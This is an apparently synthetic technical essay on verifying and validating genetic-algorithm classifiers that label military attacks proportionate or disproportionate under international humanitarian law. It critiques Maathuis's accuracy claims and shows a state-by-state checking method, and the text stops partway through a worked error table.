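# Testing and validating evolved proportionality classifiers for military decision support

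## The legal rule, the classifier and the meaning of verification and validation

International humanitarian law, which governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, bans an attack on a military target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Commanders apply this proportionality rule by judgement, usually with a legal adviser at hand. A proportionality classifier is a program meant to help them by labelling a description of a proposed attack "proportionate" or "disproportionate". It is a decision-support system, software that advises a human decision-maker but does not itself carry out the decision. Researchers have begun to produce such classifiers with genetic algorithms, a search method that starts with random solutions and evolves better ones from them. Maathuis (2026), in *Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality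 Assessment in Military Operations*, evolved a classifier that uses levels of injury, death, object damage and military advantage.

Somebody has to test a proportionality classifier before a military relies on it. A test compares the classifier's answers with the right ones. The law determines which answers are right, so this section starts with the law.

### The proportionality rule

The rule is in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. It prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian deaths, injuries to civilians, damage to civilian objects, or some combination of these, if the harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, people who plan or decide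 on an attack must refrain from launching one that fails this test, and an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that it will fail the test. Some states have not joined the Protocol, but Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a research paper for the think tank Chatham House, found general agreement that the rule is also part of customary law.

The advantage must be military, which excludes political gains and weakened civilian morale, and "concrete and direct", which excludes speculative gains. The harm need not be direct, though its likelihood affects how much weight it gets. In Gillard's example, a strike on a power station stops water purification plants, and civilians fall ill. Those illnesses count if the attacker could reasonably have foreseen each step in the chain. A classifier whose inputs cover only the people inside the blast radius therefore leaves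 out harm that the law includes.

The comparison is between the harm the attacker should have expected and the advantage the attacker anticipated, given the information reasonably available at the time and anything more the attacker happened to know. The actual outcome does not settle whether an attack was proportionate. A strike is not disproportionate because it kills twenty people whom nobody could have known were in the building, and a reckless strike is still disproportionate if it happens to hit an empty street. A tester therefore cannot mark a classifier's verdicts on past strikes right or wrong by counting the dead. The right answer is the one a person of sound judgement would have reached before the strike, and somebody has to reconstruct it.

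The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged proportionality by asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Later formulations replaced the reasonable person with a reasonable commander. The standard comes from criminal trials, where the issue was individual guilt, but Gillard treats it as useful guidance on the rule in general. A commander's sincere belief is not enough to satisfy the standard, but the ICRC's commentary on the treaty allows "a fairly broad margin of judgment". Two reasonable commanders may disagree about the same attack, so a set of test cases can contain some with no single correct label.

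The treaty sets no ratio of civilian deaths to enemy losses and no ceiling on either. Military manuals add little beyond extreme cases. Gillard cites two examples, in which bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a densely populated city would be excessive and an airstrike on an ammunition depot next to a farmer ploughing a field would not. Between cases like these, lawyers and soldiers disagree about what is excessive.

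Numbers used in military practice often come from policy. A 2010 directive to the international force in Afghanistan required commanders who approved airstrikes to determine that no civilians were present. A strike could break that directive and still satisfy the proportionality rule. A classifier trained on approvals and refusals from such a campaign would learn the policy, which is stricter than the law, so a tester needs to find out whether the training labels record the policy or the law.

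### Where the judgement falls in targeting

Targeting is the process by which military staff select and prioritise targets and match a response to each. Before any engagement in an armed conflict, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* requires a legal assessment of military necessity, the distinction between military and civilian targets, proportionality, and precautions. Gillard sets out the same duties as steps. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, then take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain if the remaining harm would be excessive. The order can vary, but it makes sense to assess proportionality late, because staff can't estimate the harm from an attack until they have chosen the weapon and the time.

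A proportionate attack can therefore still be unlawful. For example, staff might be able to strike a depot either at noon, killing three passers-by, or at midnight, killing nobody. If waiting has no drawback, the noon strike violates the duty to take precautions, however valuable the depot is. A proportionality classifier that receives only the description of the noon strike may correctly return "proportionate" even though the strike is illegal. Article 57 also requires an attacker with a choice between targets of similar military value to pick the one that endangers civilians least. A program that processes one attack at a time cannot make that comparison.

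Software already supports part of this work. In NATO doctrine, collateral damage estimation is an approximation of the casualties and damage that an operation might inadvertently cause. Several armed forces have elaborate procedures for it, which Gillard credits with promoting objectivity and consistency. These procedures produce only the estimate, and the commander decides whether the estimated harm would be excessive.

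A proportionality classifier goes one step further and gives a verdict on the weighing itself. It is fast, it can treat like cases alike, and it might prompt a tired commander to look again when its verdict differs from the commander's own. A serious objection to the whole idea is that the decision, according to Gillard, "cannot result from the application of a mechanical formula" and remains a value judgement, which the commander must make reasonably and in good faith. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues further that over-reliance on computational models may displace the contextual judgement that the law requires, and may normalise civilian harm. On either view, the classifier's verdict can be at most one input to a decision that a human must still make. A tester who accepts this has to examine both whether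 the verdict is correct and how it affects the commander's reasoning.

### How a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm searches among candidate solutions when there are too many to try one by one. The programmer first finds a way to write every candidate as a string of symbols, called a chromosome. The algorithm then runs through a cycle:

1. It generates a random set of strings, the population.
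2. It scores each string with a fitness function, the measure that decides which candidates survive.
3. It picks parents, favouring the better scorers. This is selection.
4. It joins part of one parent to part of another. This is crossover.
5. It changes an occasional symbol at random. This is mutation.

The offspring become the next generation, and steps 2 to 5 repeat until the scores stop improving or the computing budget runs out. The method needs only these scores and, as Maathuis explains, does not need a gradient, which is mathematical information about which direction leads to a better score.

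In a toy example with invented verdicts, the description of an attack has just two inputs, expected harm (low, medium or high) and military advantage (low or high). These give six possible combinations, called states. Experts have written a rule table, a fixed list of the expected verdict for every state, with 0 for proportionate and 1 for disproportionate. A complete classifier is then a string of six bits, one for each state, so there are 2^6 = 64 possible classifiers. The fitness of a string is the number of states on which it agrees with the rule table, so the best possible score is 6.

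| Expected harm | Advantage | Rule table | Parent A | Parent B | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| low | high | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| medium | low | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| medium | high | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| high | low | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| high | high | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fitness** | | | 4 | 2 | 5 |

Suppose the starting population is A (001101), B (110010), 100111 and 010000, which score 4, 2, 3 and 2, for a total fitness of 11. In Holland's original method, a string's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, as *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) notes in describing its own use of a genetic algorithm to search through combinations of AI policies. On a single draw, A then has a 4/11 chance of selection, about 36%, and B has 2/11, about 18%. Keeping B in the draw is useful because, despite its low score,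 it has the right answer for both of the states that A gets wrong.

Crossover after the third bit joins the first half of A to the second half of B to make the child 001010, which scores 5, better than either parent. The leftover halves make a second child, 110101, which scores 1 and will probably not be selected as a parent.

The good child has one error, in the last state, where it labels an attack with high harm and high advantage as proportionate. A mutation can repair this by flipping the bit for that state. If each bit flips with probability 1 in 100, the chance that a given copy of the child flips only that bit is 0.01 × 0.99^5, or just under 1 in 100. Over many copies and generations, the repair becomes likely.

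The winning string is the rule table, recovered bit by bit, because the fitness function counts only agreement with the table. If the experts had made a mistake in one row, the search would have reproduced it in the winning string, which would still have scored 6 out of 6.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

In official testing practice, verification means checking a system against its specification, and validation means checking it against the world. The current American definitions are in a September 2024 Department of Defense instruction, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*. The instruction concerns models and simulations, but the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adopts the same definitions for AI.

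Verification is the process of determining that a model accurately represents its developer's conceptual description and specifications. Validation is the process of determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its specific intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose. Verification and validation are investigations that produce evidence, while accreditation is a decision that a named person or organisation has to take.

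Under the 2024 instruction, "specific intended use" means a detailed statement of the class of problems the user wants to address, how the user will apply the model, and what kind of output it gives. For a proportionality classifier, the statement might specify that the program will advise a headquarters legal adviser on airstrikes planned at least a day ahead against buildings, using inputs from a completed collateral damage estimate. Evidence gathered for that use is of little help in judging how the same program would perform for a patrol under fire that enters its own guesses.

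Validation is hard to apply to proportionality because no instrument measures whether harm is excessive, whereas an engineer can validate a flight simulator by comparing it with real flights. The Department of Defense instruction uses "referent" to mean the codified body of knowledge about the thing being modelled. For a proportionality classifier, the natural referent is the considered judgement of competent commanders and legal advisers on described cases. The rule table cannot serve as the referent because it is the specification, and checking the classifier against it is verification rather than validation.

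"Validation" also has a second meaning in machine learning, where "validation data" are examples that developers hold back in each round of training to adjust the model and catch overfitting (learning quirks of the training examples). The Department of Defense guidebook uses both senses. A developer who reports 98% "validation accuracy" has shown that the classifier did well on held-back examples during development. If the labels on those examples came from the rule table, the figure is evidence for verification but not for validation in the first sense.

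A tester of a proportionality classifier therefore has three questions to answer:

- Does the classifier match its rules? This is verification. It means comparing verdicts with the rule table, and a computer can do most of the work.
- Are the rules right? This is validation of the rule table, and it takes people who know the law and know targeting.
- Does the whole work in use, with the inputs that staff will really have and the people who will really read the verdicts? This is validation of the complete arrangement, and it takes trials.

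Success on one question does not make up for failure on another. The classifier in the toy example could match its table perfectly while the table permits attacks that no reasonable commander would order. Even with a sound table and a perfect match, an analyst could report a warehouse as empty when thirty people are sheltering in it. The program would then give the correct verdict for a low-harm attack, although the actual attack would endanger those thirty people.

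### False clearances and false alarms

A classifier with two possible verdicts can make two kinds of error. It makes a false clearance when it labels a disproportionate attack proportionate, and a false alarm when it labels a proportionate attack disproportionate.

Test reports more often use the general terms "false positive" and "false negative", whose meanings here depend on the label being tested. The guidebook defines a false positive as a case where the classifier assigns a label that does not apply. A false clearance is therefore a false negative if the label is "disproportionate", but a false positive if the label is "proportionate". To interpret a reported false positive rate of 2%, a reader needs to know which label the developer had in mind.

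Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not distinguish false clearances from false alarms. If 20 of 100 test attacks are disproportionate, two classifiers that each make five mistakes both have an accuracy of 95%. But a classifier whose five mistakes are all false clearances approves a quarter of the attacks it should have stopped, while one whose mistakes are all false alarms catches every disproportionate attack.

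The two errors have different consequences. A commander who acts on a false clearance causes civilians harm that the law forbids, and much of it is irreversible. Acting on a false alarm delays or prevents a lawful attack, but holding back does not breach the proportionality rule, which obliges nobody to attack, and staff can often return with a smaller weapon or at a better hour. False alarms are also easier to notice, because anyone who wanted to carry out the plan has a reason to check them. A false clearance agrees with the plan, so people may not check it.

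False alarms can still do harm. If one prevents an attack on an artillery battery, the battery may go on shelling a town. If the classifier raises them constantly, its users will also learn to ignore the word "disproportionate", even when it is correct. The treaty does not specify how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one false clearance, and the people who commission the test should decide this before they see the results.

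## How a genetic algorithm learns the rule table, and what its accuracy shows

Maathuis's evolved classifier works on the same principle as the six-state toy classifier, with four inputs instead of two. One version reached 100% accuracy and another 96.3%. Both figures measure how closely a search reproduced a rule table that the programmer already had, so they are very weak evidence of how the classifier would do on anything else.

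### The model and its results

Three of the inputs describe civilian harm: injury (low, medium or high), death (low, medium or high) and damage to civilian objects (yes or no). The fourth is military advantage (low, medium or high). That gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 states. A policy gives a verdict for each state, so it is now a string of 54 bits, and there are 2^54 possible policies, about 18 quadrillion.

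Maathuis ran the search on two rule tables. The injury input covers only physical injury in the first table and also includes psychological harm in the second. Both tables have 54 states because they differ only in what the injury levels mean and, as a result, in some of the verdicts.

Fitness is again the number of states on which a policy agrees with the rule table, here between 0 and 54. The published settings are:

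- a starting population of 50 to 100 random policies;
- selection by tournament (the best of a few policies drawn at random becomes a parent) or by roulette wheel (the score-proportional draw of the toy example);
- crossover at a rate of about 0.8, either at one point or uniform, which takes each bit at random from one parent or the other;
- mutation that flips each bit with a probability of about 0.01;
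- 500 to 1,000 generations, or fewer if the scores stop improving.

A random policy matches any table on 27 of the 54 states on average, and the best of 100 random policies matches about 36. With physical harm only, the best policy matched all 54 states by generation 120. With psychological harm included, it matched 52, or 96.3%, by generation 250. Maathuis also tracked diversity, the average number of bits on which two policies in the population differ. Diversity fell sharply until generation 80 in the run with physical harm only, and stayed moderate until about generation 150 in the run that included psychological harm.

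The policy classifies 96.3% of the 54 states correctly. Its two remaining errors are both among the six states that combine medium psychological harm with high military advantage, so it gets a third of that group wrong. These states represent attacks on valuable targets, where a commander has the most reason to hope for a "proportionate" classification.

### The training rules are also the test

The reported accuracy is the best policy's fitness divided by 54. The same comparisons decide which policies survive and produce the final score, so the classifier is not tested on any new cases. The confusion matrix presents the results of these same comparisons as counts of right and wrong verdicts for each label.

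Testing on held-back examples, the usual remedy, would not help here. Suppose a tester removes ten states from the fitness function and evolves a policy on the other 44. The bits for the ten hidden states then have no effect on any score, and mutation turns 0 into 1 as readily as 1 into 0. Every possible starting population has an equally likely counterpart in which one hidden bit is flipped in every policy, and the two populations evolve in the same way except for that bit. The final policy therefore has a probability of one half of being right about each hidden state.

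On ten hidden states, it would have the same odds as someone calling ten coin tosses. It would get about five right on average, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten and about a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more.

The policies in the population may still come to agree on a hidden bit. A policy that does well on the scored states leaves many descendants, which inherit its hidden bits along with the useful ones. Diversity then decreases in the hidden bits too, although chance determines the values they settle on. Falling diversity is therefore not evidence that the search has learned anything about a particular state.

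All this follows from the encoding, in which nothing connects one state to another. A lawyer who has decided that an attack with medium deaths and low advantage is disproportionate can infer that it would also be disproportionate if the deaths were high and everything else were the same. The bit string cannot extend a judgment from one state to another in this way. A classifier that compared a weighted sum of harm levels with the advantage could, because it would apply the same weights to every state.

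With one free bit per state, the method cannot produce models that "generalize beyond their initial rule sets", a need Maathuis presents it as answering. No state is left to generalise to if the experts have supplied all 54 verdicts. If they have left some out, the classifier's answers for those states are random but look the same as its other answers.

The evolved policy agrees with the rule table in all 54 cases. This is a verification result, and a direct copy of the table would produce the same result.

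### Every rule table is equally easy to learn

Maathuis attributes the slower and less complete result for the table with psychological harm to a "more rugged fitness landscape". In this landscape, a policy's height is its score, and policies that differ by one bit are neighbours. A rugged landscape has many local peaks, where changing any one bit lowers the score even though a better policy exists elsewhere, and a search can get stuck on one of them. According to Maathuis, the physical-harm table has a single peak that is easy to find, while the table with psychological harm has several.

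This can't be right, because the fitness function is equivalent to OneMax, a standard exercise in research on evolutionary algorithms. In OneMax, the score of a bit string is the number of ones in it. The proportionality problem takes this form when each policy is written as a bit string, with a 1 wherever it agrees with the rule table and a 0 wherever it does not.

In the toy example, the rule table is 001011. Parent A, 001101, agrees with the table in positions 1, 2, 3 and 6, so its agreement string is 111001, which has four ones and gives a fitness of 4. Parent B, 110010, has the agreement string 000110. Crossover after the third bit produces the child 001010, and the same crossover on the agreement strings produces 111110, which is the child's agreement string. When mutation flips a bit of a policy, it flips the same bit of the agreement string. Selection depends only on fitness, which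 is the same whether we track policies or agreement strings. A random policy also has a random agreement string, whatever the table contains. Every run on any rule table is therefore a run of OneMax with the bits relabelled.

The point is familiar in that field. Doerr (2016), in *Optimal Parameter Settings for the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm*, defines a generalised OneMax as the number of positions in which a string agrees with a fixed target string, and notes that an algorithm performs the same for every target if it treats bit positions and bit values symmetrically. *Optimal Parameter Choices Through Self-Adjustment* (2015) likewise states that the algorithms researchers typically study show "exactly the same optimization behavior" on all these functions. One-point crossover does not quite meet Doerr's condition, since it tends to keep neighbouring bits together. But relabelling changes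 only whether 0 or 1 counts as correct and does not move any bits, so the conclusion still holds.

OneMax has no local peaks, because a policy with k errors has k neighbours that score one point higher, one for each error it could fix. From 52 out of 54, flipping either wrong bit gives 53, and flipping the other then gives 54. *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution* (2015) calls OneMax an easy hill-climbing task, and the easiest function with a unique best solution for evolutionary algorithms that use only standard mutation. Adding psychological harm changes which verdicts are correct but not the shape of the fitness landscape.

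The search is easy despite the 18 quadrillion possible policies, because the fitness function scores each state separately. The problem therefore breaks down into 54 yes-or-no questions, and copying the answers from the table takes 54 steps.

The problem is easy even though the genetic algorithm never reads the table and works only from total scores. A simple search can start with any policy, flip one bit at a time, and keep each flip that raises the score. It finds the perfect policy after scoring 55 policies, including the starting one. A genetic algorithm with a population of 50 to 100 needs between 6,000 and 12,000 scorings to reach generation 120. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) gives a lower theoretical requirement for an unrestricted method, on the order of n/log n scorings for a string of n bits.

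### What could have caused the two errors

If the content of the table can't explain the shortfall, the remaining possible causes are chance, the settings, and a fault in the implementation. Maathuis gives one result for each table and doesn't state how many runs produced it, so we can't tell these causes apart from the published numbers alone, though some arithmetic narrows them down a little.

For a policy that scores 52 out of 54, the probability that mutation repairs one of its two errors and changes nothing else is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99^53, or about 1.2%. If most of a population of 100 has that score, roughly one repaired copy appears in each generation, which gives plenty of opportunity over 250 generations. Bad luck in finding repairs is therefore a weak explanation on its own for the remaining errors, and it makes more sense to ask whether the algorithm kept the repairs it found.

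Roulette selection is bad at keeping high-scoring policies. A policy that scores 53 is only 2% more likely to become a parent than one that scores 52, while mutation flips at least one correct bit in about 41% of its copies. If crossover mixes the bits thoroughly and p is the share of the population that has a given bit right, then each generation roulette selection raises p by about (1 − p)/54 and mutation lowers it by 0.01 × (2p − 1). The two effects balance at p ≈ 0.74, which corresponds to an average score of about 40 out of 54. At that average, a population of 100 would almost never contain a perfect policy.

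Theorists have found the same weakness in general form. Neumann, Oliveto and Witt showed that a simple genetic algorithm with roulette selection and no crossover very probably needs exponential time to solve OneMax. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014) explains that members of a population usually have similar scores, so selection in proportion to score is close to random. Oliveto and Witt extended the result to uniform crossover in small populations. *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift* (2020) proves that, with overwhelming probability, the version without crossover will not reach 97.1% of the maximum score in any reasonable time. For 54 bits that threshold is 52.4, close to the 52 that Maathuis reports, but the match is probably a coincidence because the theorem concerns very long strings and Maathuis's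 algorithm uses crossover.

Given these results, the perfect run with physical harm probably used either tournament selection or a rule that carries the best policy unchanged into the next generation, though the published list of operators includes no such rule. Maathuis kept the population size, crossover rate and mutation rate the same for both tables, but does not say which form of selection each run used. If the run with psychological harm used roulette-wheel selection, that alone could explain its two errors.

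Maathuis suggests a larger population or a higher mutation rate, but with roulette selection, a higher mutation rate would spoil more correct bits and make the problem worse. *Runtime Analysis of Fitness-Proportionate Selection on Linear Functions* (2019) reports that this kind of algorithm performs efficiently on OneMax if the scores are rescaled so that small differences count for more, or if the mutation rate is cut to 1/(6n²), which is about 1 in 17,500 for 54 bits.

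The most worrying explanation would be a fault in the implementation. For instance, the table might contain two contradictory rows for one state, or a misspelt label that no verdict can match, and then every run would fall short of 54. The two errors share both an injury level and an advantage level, which weakly suggests such a fault. But two errors placed on states at random would share both levels with a chance of 5 in 53, or about 9%, which is too high for the overlap to prove anything.

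A tester can find the cause of the errors with little effort by running the search fifty times with different random seeds and recording which states each final policy gets wrong. Errors in the same two states every time would mean that the table or the code has a fault, while errors scattered across the table would mean that the settings allow the search to lose improvements it has found.

### Baselines and the sister models

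An accuracy figure needs a baseline, and the obvious one is a program that ignores its input and always returns the more common label. Calculating that baseline requires the number of disproportionate states in the table, which Maathuis reports for the same 54 states in *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*. With physical harm only, 34 states are proportionate and 20 are disproportionate, and including psychological harm changes the counts to 32 and 22.

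A program that always answers "proportionate" would therefore score 34/54 (63.0%) on the physical-harm table and 32/54 (59.3%) on the other, even though it would misclassify every disproportionate attack.

A classifier that ignored psychological harm might match the published accuracy of 96.3%. Two more states are disproportionate once psychological harm counts, so if the genetic algorithm used these same tables, the tables differ in at least two states. If they differ in exactly two, the perfect policy for physical harm, unchanged, would score 52 out of 54, or 96.3%, on the table with psychological harm. Both errors would be false clearances, amounting to 9% of the disproportionate states. The two states that the algorithm missed may be the two whose verdicts changed. The papers do not show whether they are, but anyone with both tables could check quickly.

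There may be more than one version of the table that includes psychological harm. Maathuis's *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* reports 30 proportionate and 24 disproportionate states for it, against 32 and 22 in the Q-learning paper. Maathuis's *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations with Cellular Automation* tabulates starting shares of 62.8% and 59.9% proportionate, which fit 34 and 32 of 54 states, but its text gives 49.0% and 46.5%. A tester should insist on a numbered version of the table before reading any accuracy figure. The system dynamics and cellular automation models have no learning step. They look up each verdict in the table and use it in a simulation, and the lookup works.

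Q-learning, the method that gave the label counts, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out answers and receives rewards. Maathuis showed the program one state at a time and gave it +10 if its verdict matched the expert rule and −10 if it did not. The program keeps a running estimate of the value of each verdict in each state (108 numbers) and learns to choose the verdict with the higher value. It reached 100% on both tables. For psychological harm, Maathuis tried three learning rates and three exploration rates (how often the program picks a verdict at random) and kept the best combination. The score is no more informative than the genetic algorithm's, because with only two possible verdicts, a single reward is enough to identify the right one for a state. A program that remembers each reward therefore needs only 54 trials, one per state.

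The perfect score on the table with psychological harm is useful in another way, since it confirms that nothing about those rules resists learning.

Maathuis tested two further reinforcement-learning methods in *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*. PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of the verdicts in small steps, got 100% on both tables. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, got only about 44% and 41%, which is worse than random guessing. If the tables are the same, it is also well below the accuracy of always answering "proportionate". Yet SARSA's average reward in training had levelled off early and showed no sign of a problem. Maathuis attributes the poor result to a bias in the way SARSA updates its estimates and to too little exploration, and acknowledges possible overfitting as a limitation of the study.

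| Method | Accuracy, physical harm only | Accuracy, psychological harm included |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the rule table | 100% | 100% |
| Genetic algorithm | 100% | 96.3% |
| Q-learning | 100% | 100% |
| PPO | 100% | 100% |
| SARSA | about 44% | about 41% |
| Always "proportionate" (34 and 32 states) | 63.0% | 59.3% |

Maathuis's *Artificial Immune System for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* describes a program that generates random "detectors". Each detector is one of the 54 states and flags any attack that matches it exactly. In the variant called negative selection, the program deletes detectors that match proportionate states, aiming for the remaining ones to cover the disproportionate states. With 50 detectors and physical harm only, the system caught 70% of disproportionate cases and wrongly flagged 12% of proportionate ones. With psychological harm included, it caught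 90% and wrongly flagged 6%.

The program's result is poor, because a short list of the disproportionate states would catch all of them and raise no false alarms. The 30% of disproportionate states that the program missed with physical harm only are false clearances. Since detectors match exactly, removing every detector that matched a proportionate state would also have eliminated all false alarms, so the program presumably checked its detectors against only a sample of those states.

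The same paper includes a variant that evolves its detectors by cloning and mutating the successful ones. When only physical harm counted, after 20 generations it caught about 22% of disproportionate cases and raised false alarms on about 38% of proportionate ones, so it was more likely to flag a proportionate attack than a disproportionate one. With psychological harm included, it caught about 50%, with 20% false alarms. Maathuis concludes that taking psychological harm into account improves detection. But the list would be perfect for either table, so the difference comes from how well the detectors happened to cover the states and doesn't show which definition of harm is better.

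The oldest of these models, and the least like a lookup table, is the neuro-fuzzy system that Maathuis and Scharringa trained in *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*. A neural network tunes its if-then rules, whose terms apply by degrees, so harm can be partly "medium" and partly "high". The system's accuracy in distinguishing proportionate from disproportionate was 0.72 with physical harm only and 0.64 with psychological harm included. The F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of relevant cases caught, were 0.63 and 0.61.

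The neuro-fuzzy system's score of 0.72 cannot be soundly compared with the 63.0% baseline, because Maathuis and Scharringa do not report how many of their cases carried each label. The cases are probably different too, since an example rule in their paper uses a level of advantage abbreviated "VL", presumably "very low", which does not exist in the 54-state table. If 75% of their cases were proportionate, always answering "proportionate" would beat the model, whereas 0.72 would be a modest gain if only half were. The score also does not make the neuro-fuzzy system a worse idea than the genetic algorithm. Its rules apply to many cases at once, so it could in principle get an unfamiliar case right by applying a rule rather than by chance.

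### Where evolution could earn its place

Several of Maathuis's arguments for the genetic algorithm do not depend on the accuracy figures. One is that the result is readable. Anyone can decode the winning string state by state and see what the classifier would advise in all 54 situations, which is impossible with a large neural network. This is useful to a legal adviser or an auditor. But the rule table is just as readable, and the evolved policy is readable only because it has the same format.

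The search's ability to cope with noise and partial knowledge of the rules is another argument for it, but a weak one. As in the hidden-state argument, the policy's output is a guess wherever the rules are missing. For noise, suppose that five legal advisers each label all 54 states and sometimes disagree, and that a policy earns a point for every adviser it agrees with on every state. The best policy is then the majority verdict for each state. A genetic algorithm might well find that policy, but counting the votes finds it immediately and without error.

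The case for using a genetic algorithm is stronger for problems that nobody has tried yet. Maathuis proposes adding further objectives, such as reducing the variation in civilian risk, letting the rules of engagement change over time, and combining the method with neural networks so that it can handle continuous measurements. Genetic algorithms have a good record on some problems of this kind. One example in the paper is the antenna of NASA's ST5 spacecraft. Engineers evolved its odd shape to meet requirements on its radiation pattern. They had no table of correct shapes to copy and could only score each candidate, and a bend in one part of the wire changed what shape the other parts needed.

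A proportionality problem could have that structure. Suppose a military wanted a classifier with at most five plain-language rules that agreed as closely as possible with many advisers' judgements on detailed cases. Each rule would affect many cases, the best choice for each would depend on the others, and simple counting would not find the best set. Evolutionary search would be a sensible way to look for it, and might also be sensible for learning from after-action reports.

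Larger problems would also require a different encoding. Ten inputs with three levels each make 3^10 = 59,049 states. If experts labelled 1,000 of them, a string with one bit per state would be right on about half of the remaining 58,049. A small set of shared rules could do better than chance, and accuracy on held-out cases would become informative, because rules evolved on some cases would also determine the verdicts on others.

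## Comparing the classifier with its rule table, state by state

When a classifier has only 54 possible inputs, a tester can run it on all of them. Comparing the verdicts with the rule table takes a fraction of a second and lists every state where they differ. Most of the effort goes into making sure that the list is correct and that someone reads it carefully.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the policy. Save the exact program that will go to users, switch off any further learning, and record the version of both the program and the rule table.
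2. Run the frozen program on every state.
3. List every disagreement, with all four input levels and both verdicts.
4. Sort the list by direction (false clearance or false alarm) and by severity.
5. Evolve the policy again from many random seeds, and make the same list for each run.

Someone other than the trainer should write the program that does the comparing.

Freezing the policy is necessary because figures from training describe a policy that is still changing. In Maathuis's SARSA run with physical harm only, the reward settled at an average of +48 per episode, but the reported accuracy was about 44%. With 10 points won or lost on each verdict, a policy that is right 44% of the time loses an average of 1.2 points per verdict, so it can't average +48 at any episode length. Either the two figures describe different policies or one of them is wrong. PPO, in the same paper, levelled off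 near +52 with 100% accuracy. If its episodes were the same length, SARSA was getting most of its training verdicts right, and the mistake may be in the accuracy calculation. Running a frozen policy through a second comparison program would show whether it is.

Sorting errors by direction can reveal bad errors that a good average hides. Aviation researchers found this problem in ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers calculated the advice for every situation in advance and stored it in very large tables. Other researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less memory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel et al., 2026) compared five of these networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables 92% to 99% of the time on states that need no action, but only 57%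 to 70% of the time on states where the drone has to turn. Most states need no action, so overall accuracy mainly reflects the easy ones.

A simple way to measure the severity of a mistake is to count the one-level input changes needed to reach a state with the opposite verdict in the table. One change means a close call, and more changes mean a worse mistake. The list should also show the input levels, since wrongly clearing an attack that kills many people is worse than wrongly clearing one that damages a shed.

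Errors that recur in the same state across repeated runs suggest a problem in the table or the code. If each of 50 runs ended with two errors in random places, any given state would be wrong in about two runs, so a state that is wrong in ten needs an explanation. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study of simplified collision-avoidance tables, trained every network design five times and plotted the full range of results. Beyond 50 to 100 nodes per layer, extra nodes barely changed the median but made the runs differ much more. Still, only one policy goes to users, and its errors matter even if the average over 50 seeds is good.

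### Why a complete check is a proof

Testing only some of the states gives an estimate of how closely the program agrees with the table. If a tester drew 20 of the 54 states at random, a program with two errors would have a 39% chance of passing with no disagreements. Testing all 54 states checks every case covered by the claim "This program agrees with version 3 of the table." The result therefore needs no confidence interval, provided that the program always gives the same verdict for the same input.

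The method works for far more than 54 states. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, ran a small collision-avoidance network on all 860,672 points of its input grid in 0.4 seconds and a larger one in 0.9 seconds. Real measurements fall between grid points, so they added a step that rounds each measurement to the nearest point before it reaches the network. The network then receives only grid points, so the check covers every possible measurement. The check can also run on the deployed program, which avoids the arithmetic discrepancies that sometimes make mathematical analysis tools give wrong results. Christensen and colleagues checked networks for vertical avoidance on more than 36 million points.

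For a proportionality classifier, an analyst does the rounding by recording an estimate of, say, twelve deaths as "medium". The proof covers what the classifier then does with "medium", but not whether "medium" was the right level.

A state-by-state comparison also doesn't cover what happens when people act on one verdict after another. Researchers had mostly checked the ACAS Xu networks one answer at a time, for example by confirming that a network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together, working backwards from collisions. They found encounters that end in a collision even when the sensors are perfect, the advice is followed instantly and the intruder flies in a straight line.

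### An invented rule and a policy with two errors

The rule in this example is invented, has no legal authority and is not Maathuis's table. Injury (i), deaths (d) and advantage (m) each range from 0 (low) to 2 (high), and object damage (o) is 0 or 1. The harm score is i + 2d + o, so deaths count double. An attack is disproportionate when its harm score exceeds 2m + 2.

| Military advantage | Limit on the harm score | Disproportionate states | Proportionate states |
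|---|---|---|---|
| Low (m = 0) | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Medium (m = 1) | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| High (m = 2) | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Total | | 19 | 35 |

Suppose that a genetic algorithm evolves a policy that matches this table on 52 of the 54 states. The complete comparison gives the following list, with each state written as (i, d, o, m):

| State | Harm score | Limit | Table | Policy | Steps to a proportionate state |
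|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0, 1) | 5 | 4 | disproportionate | proportionate | 1 |
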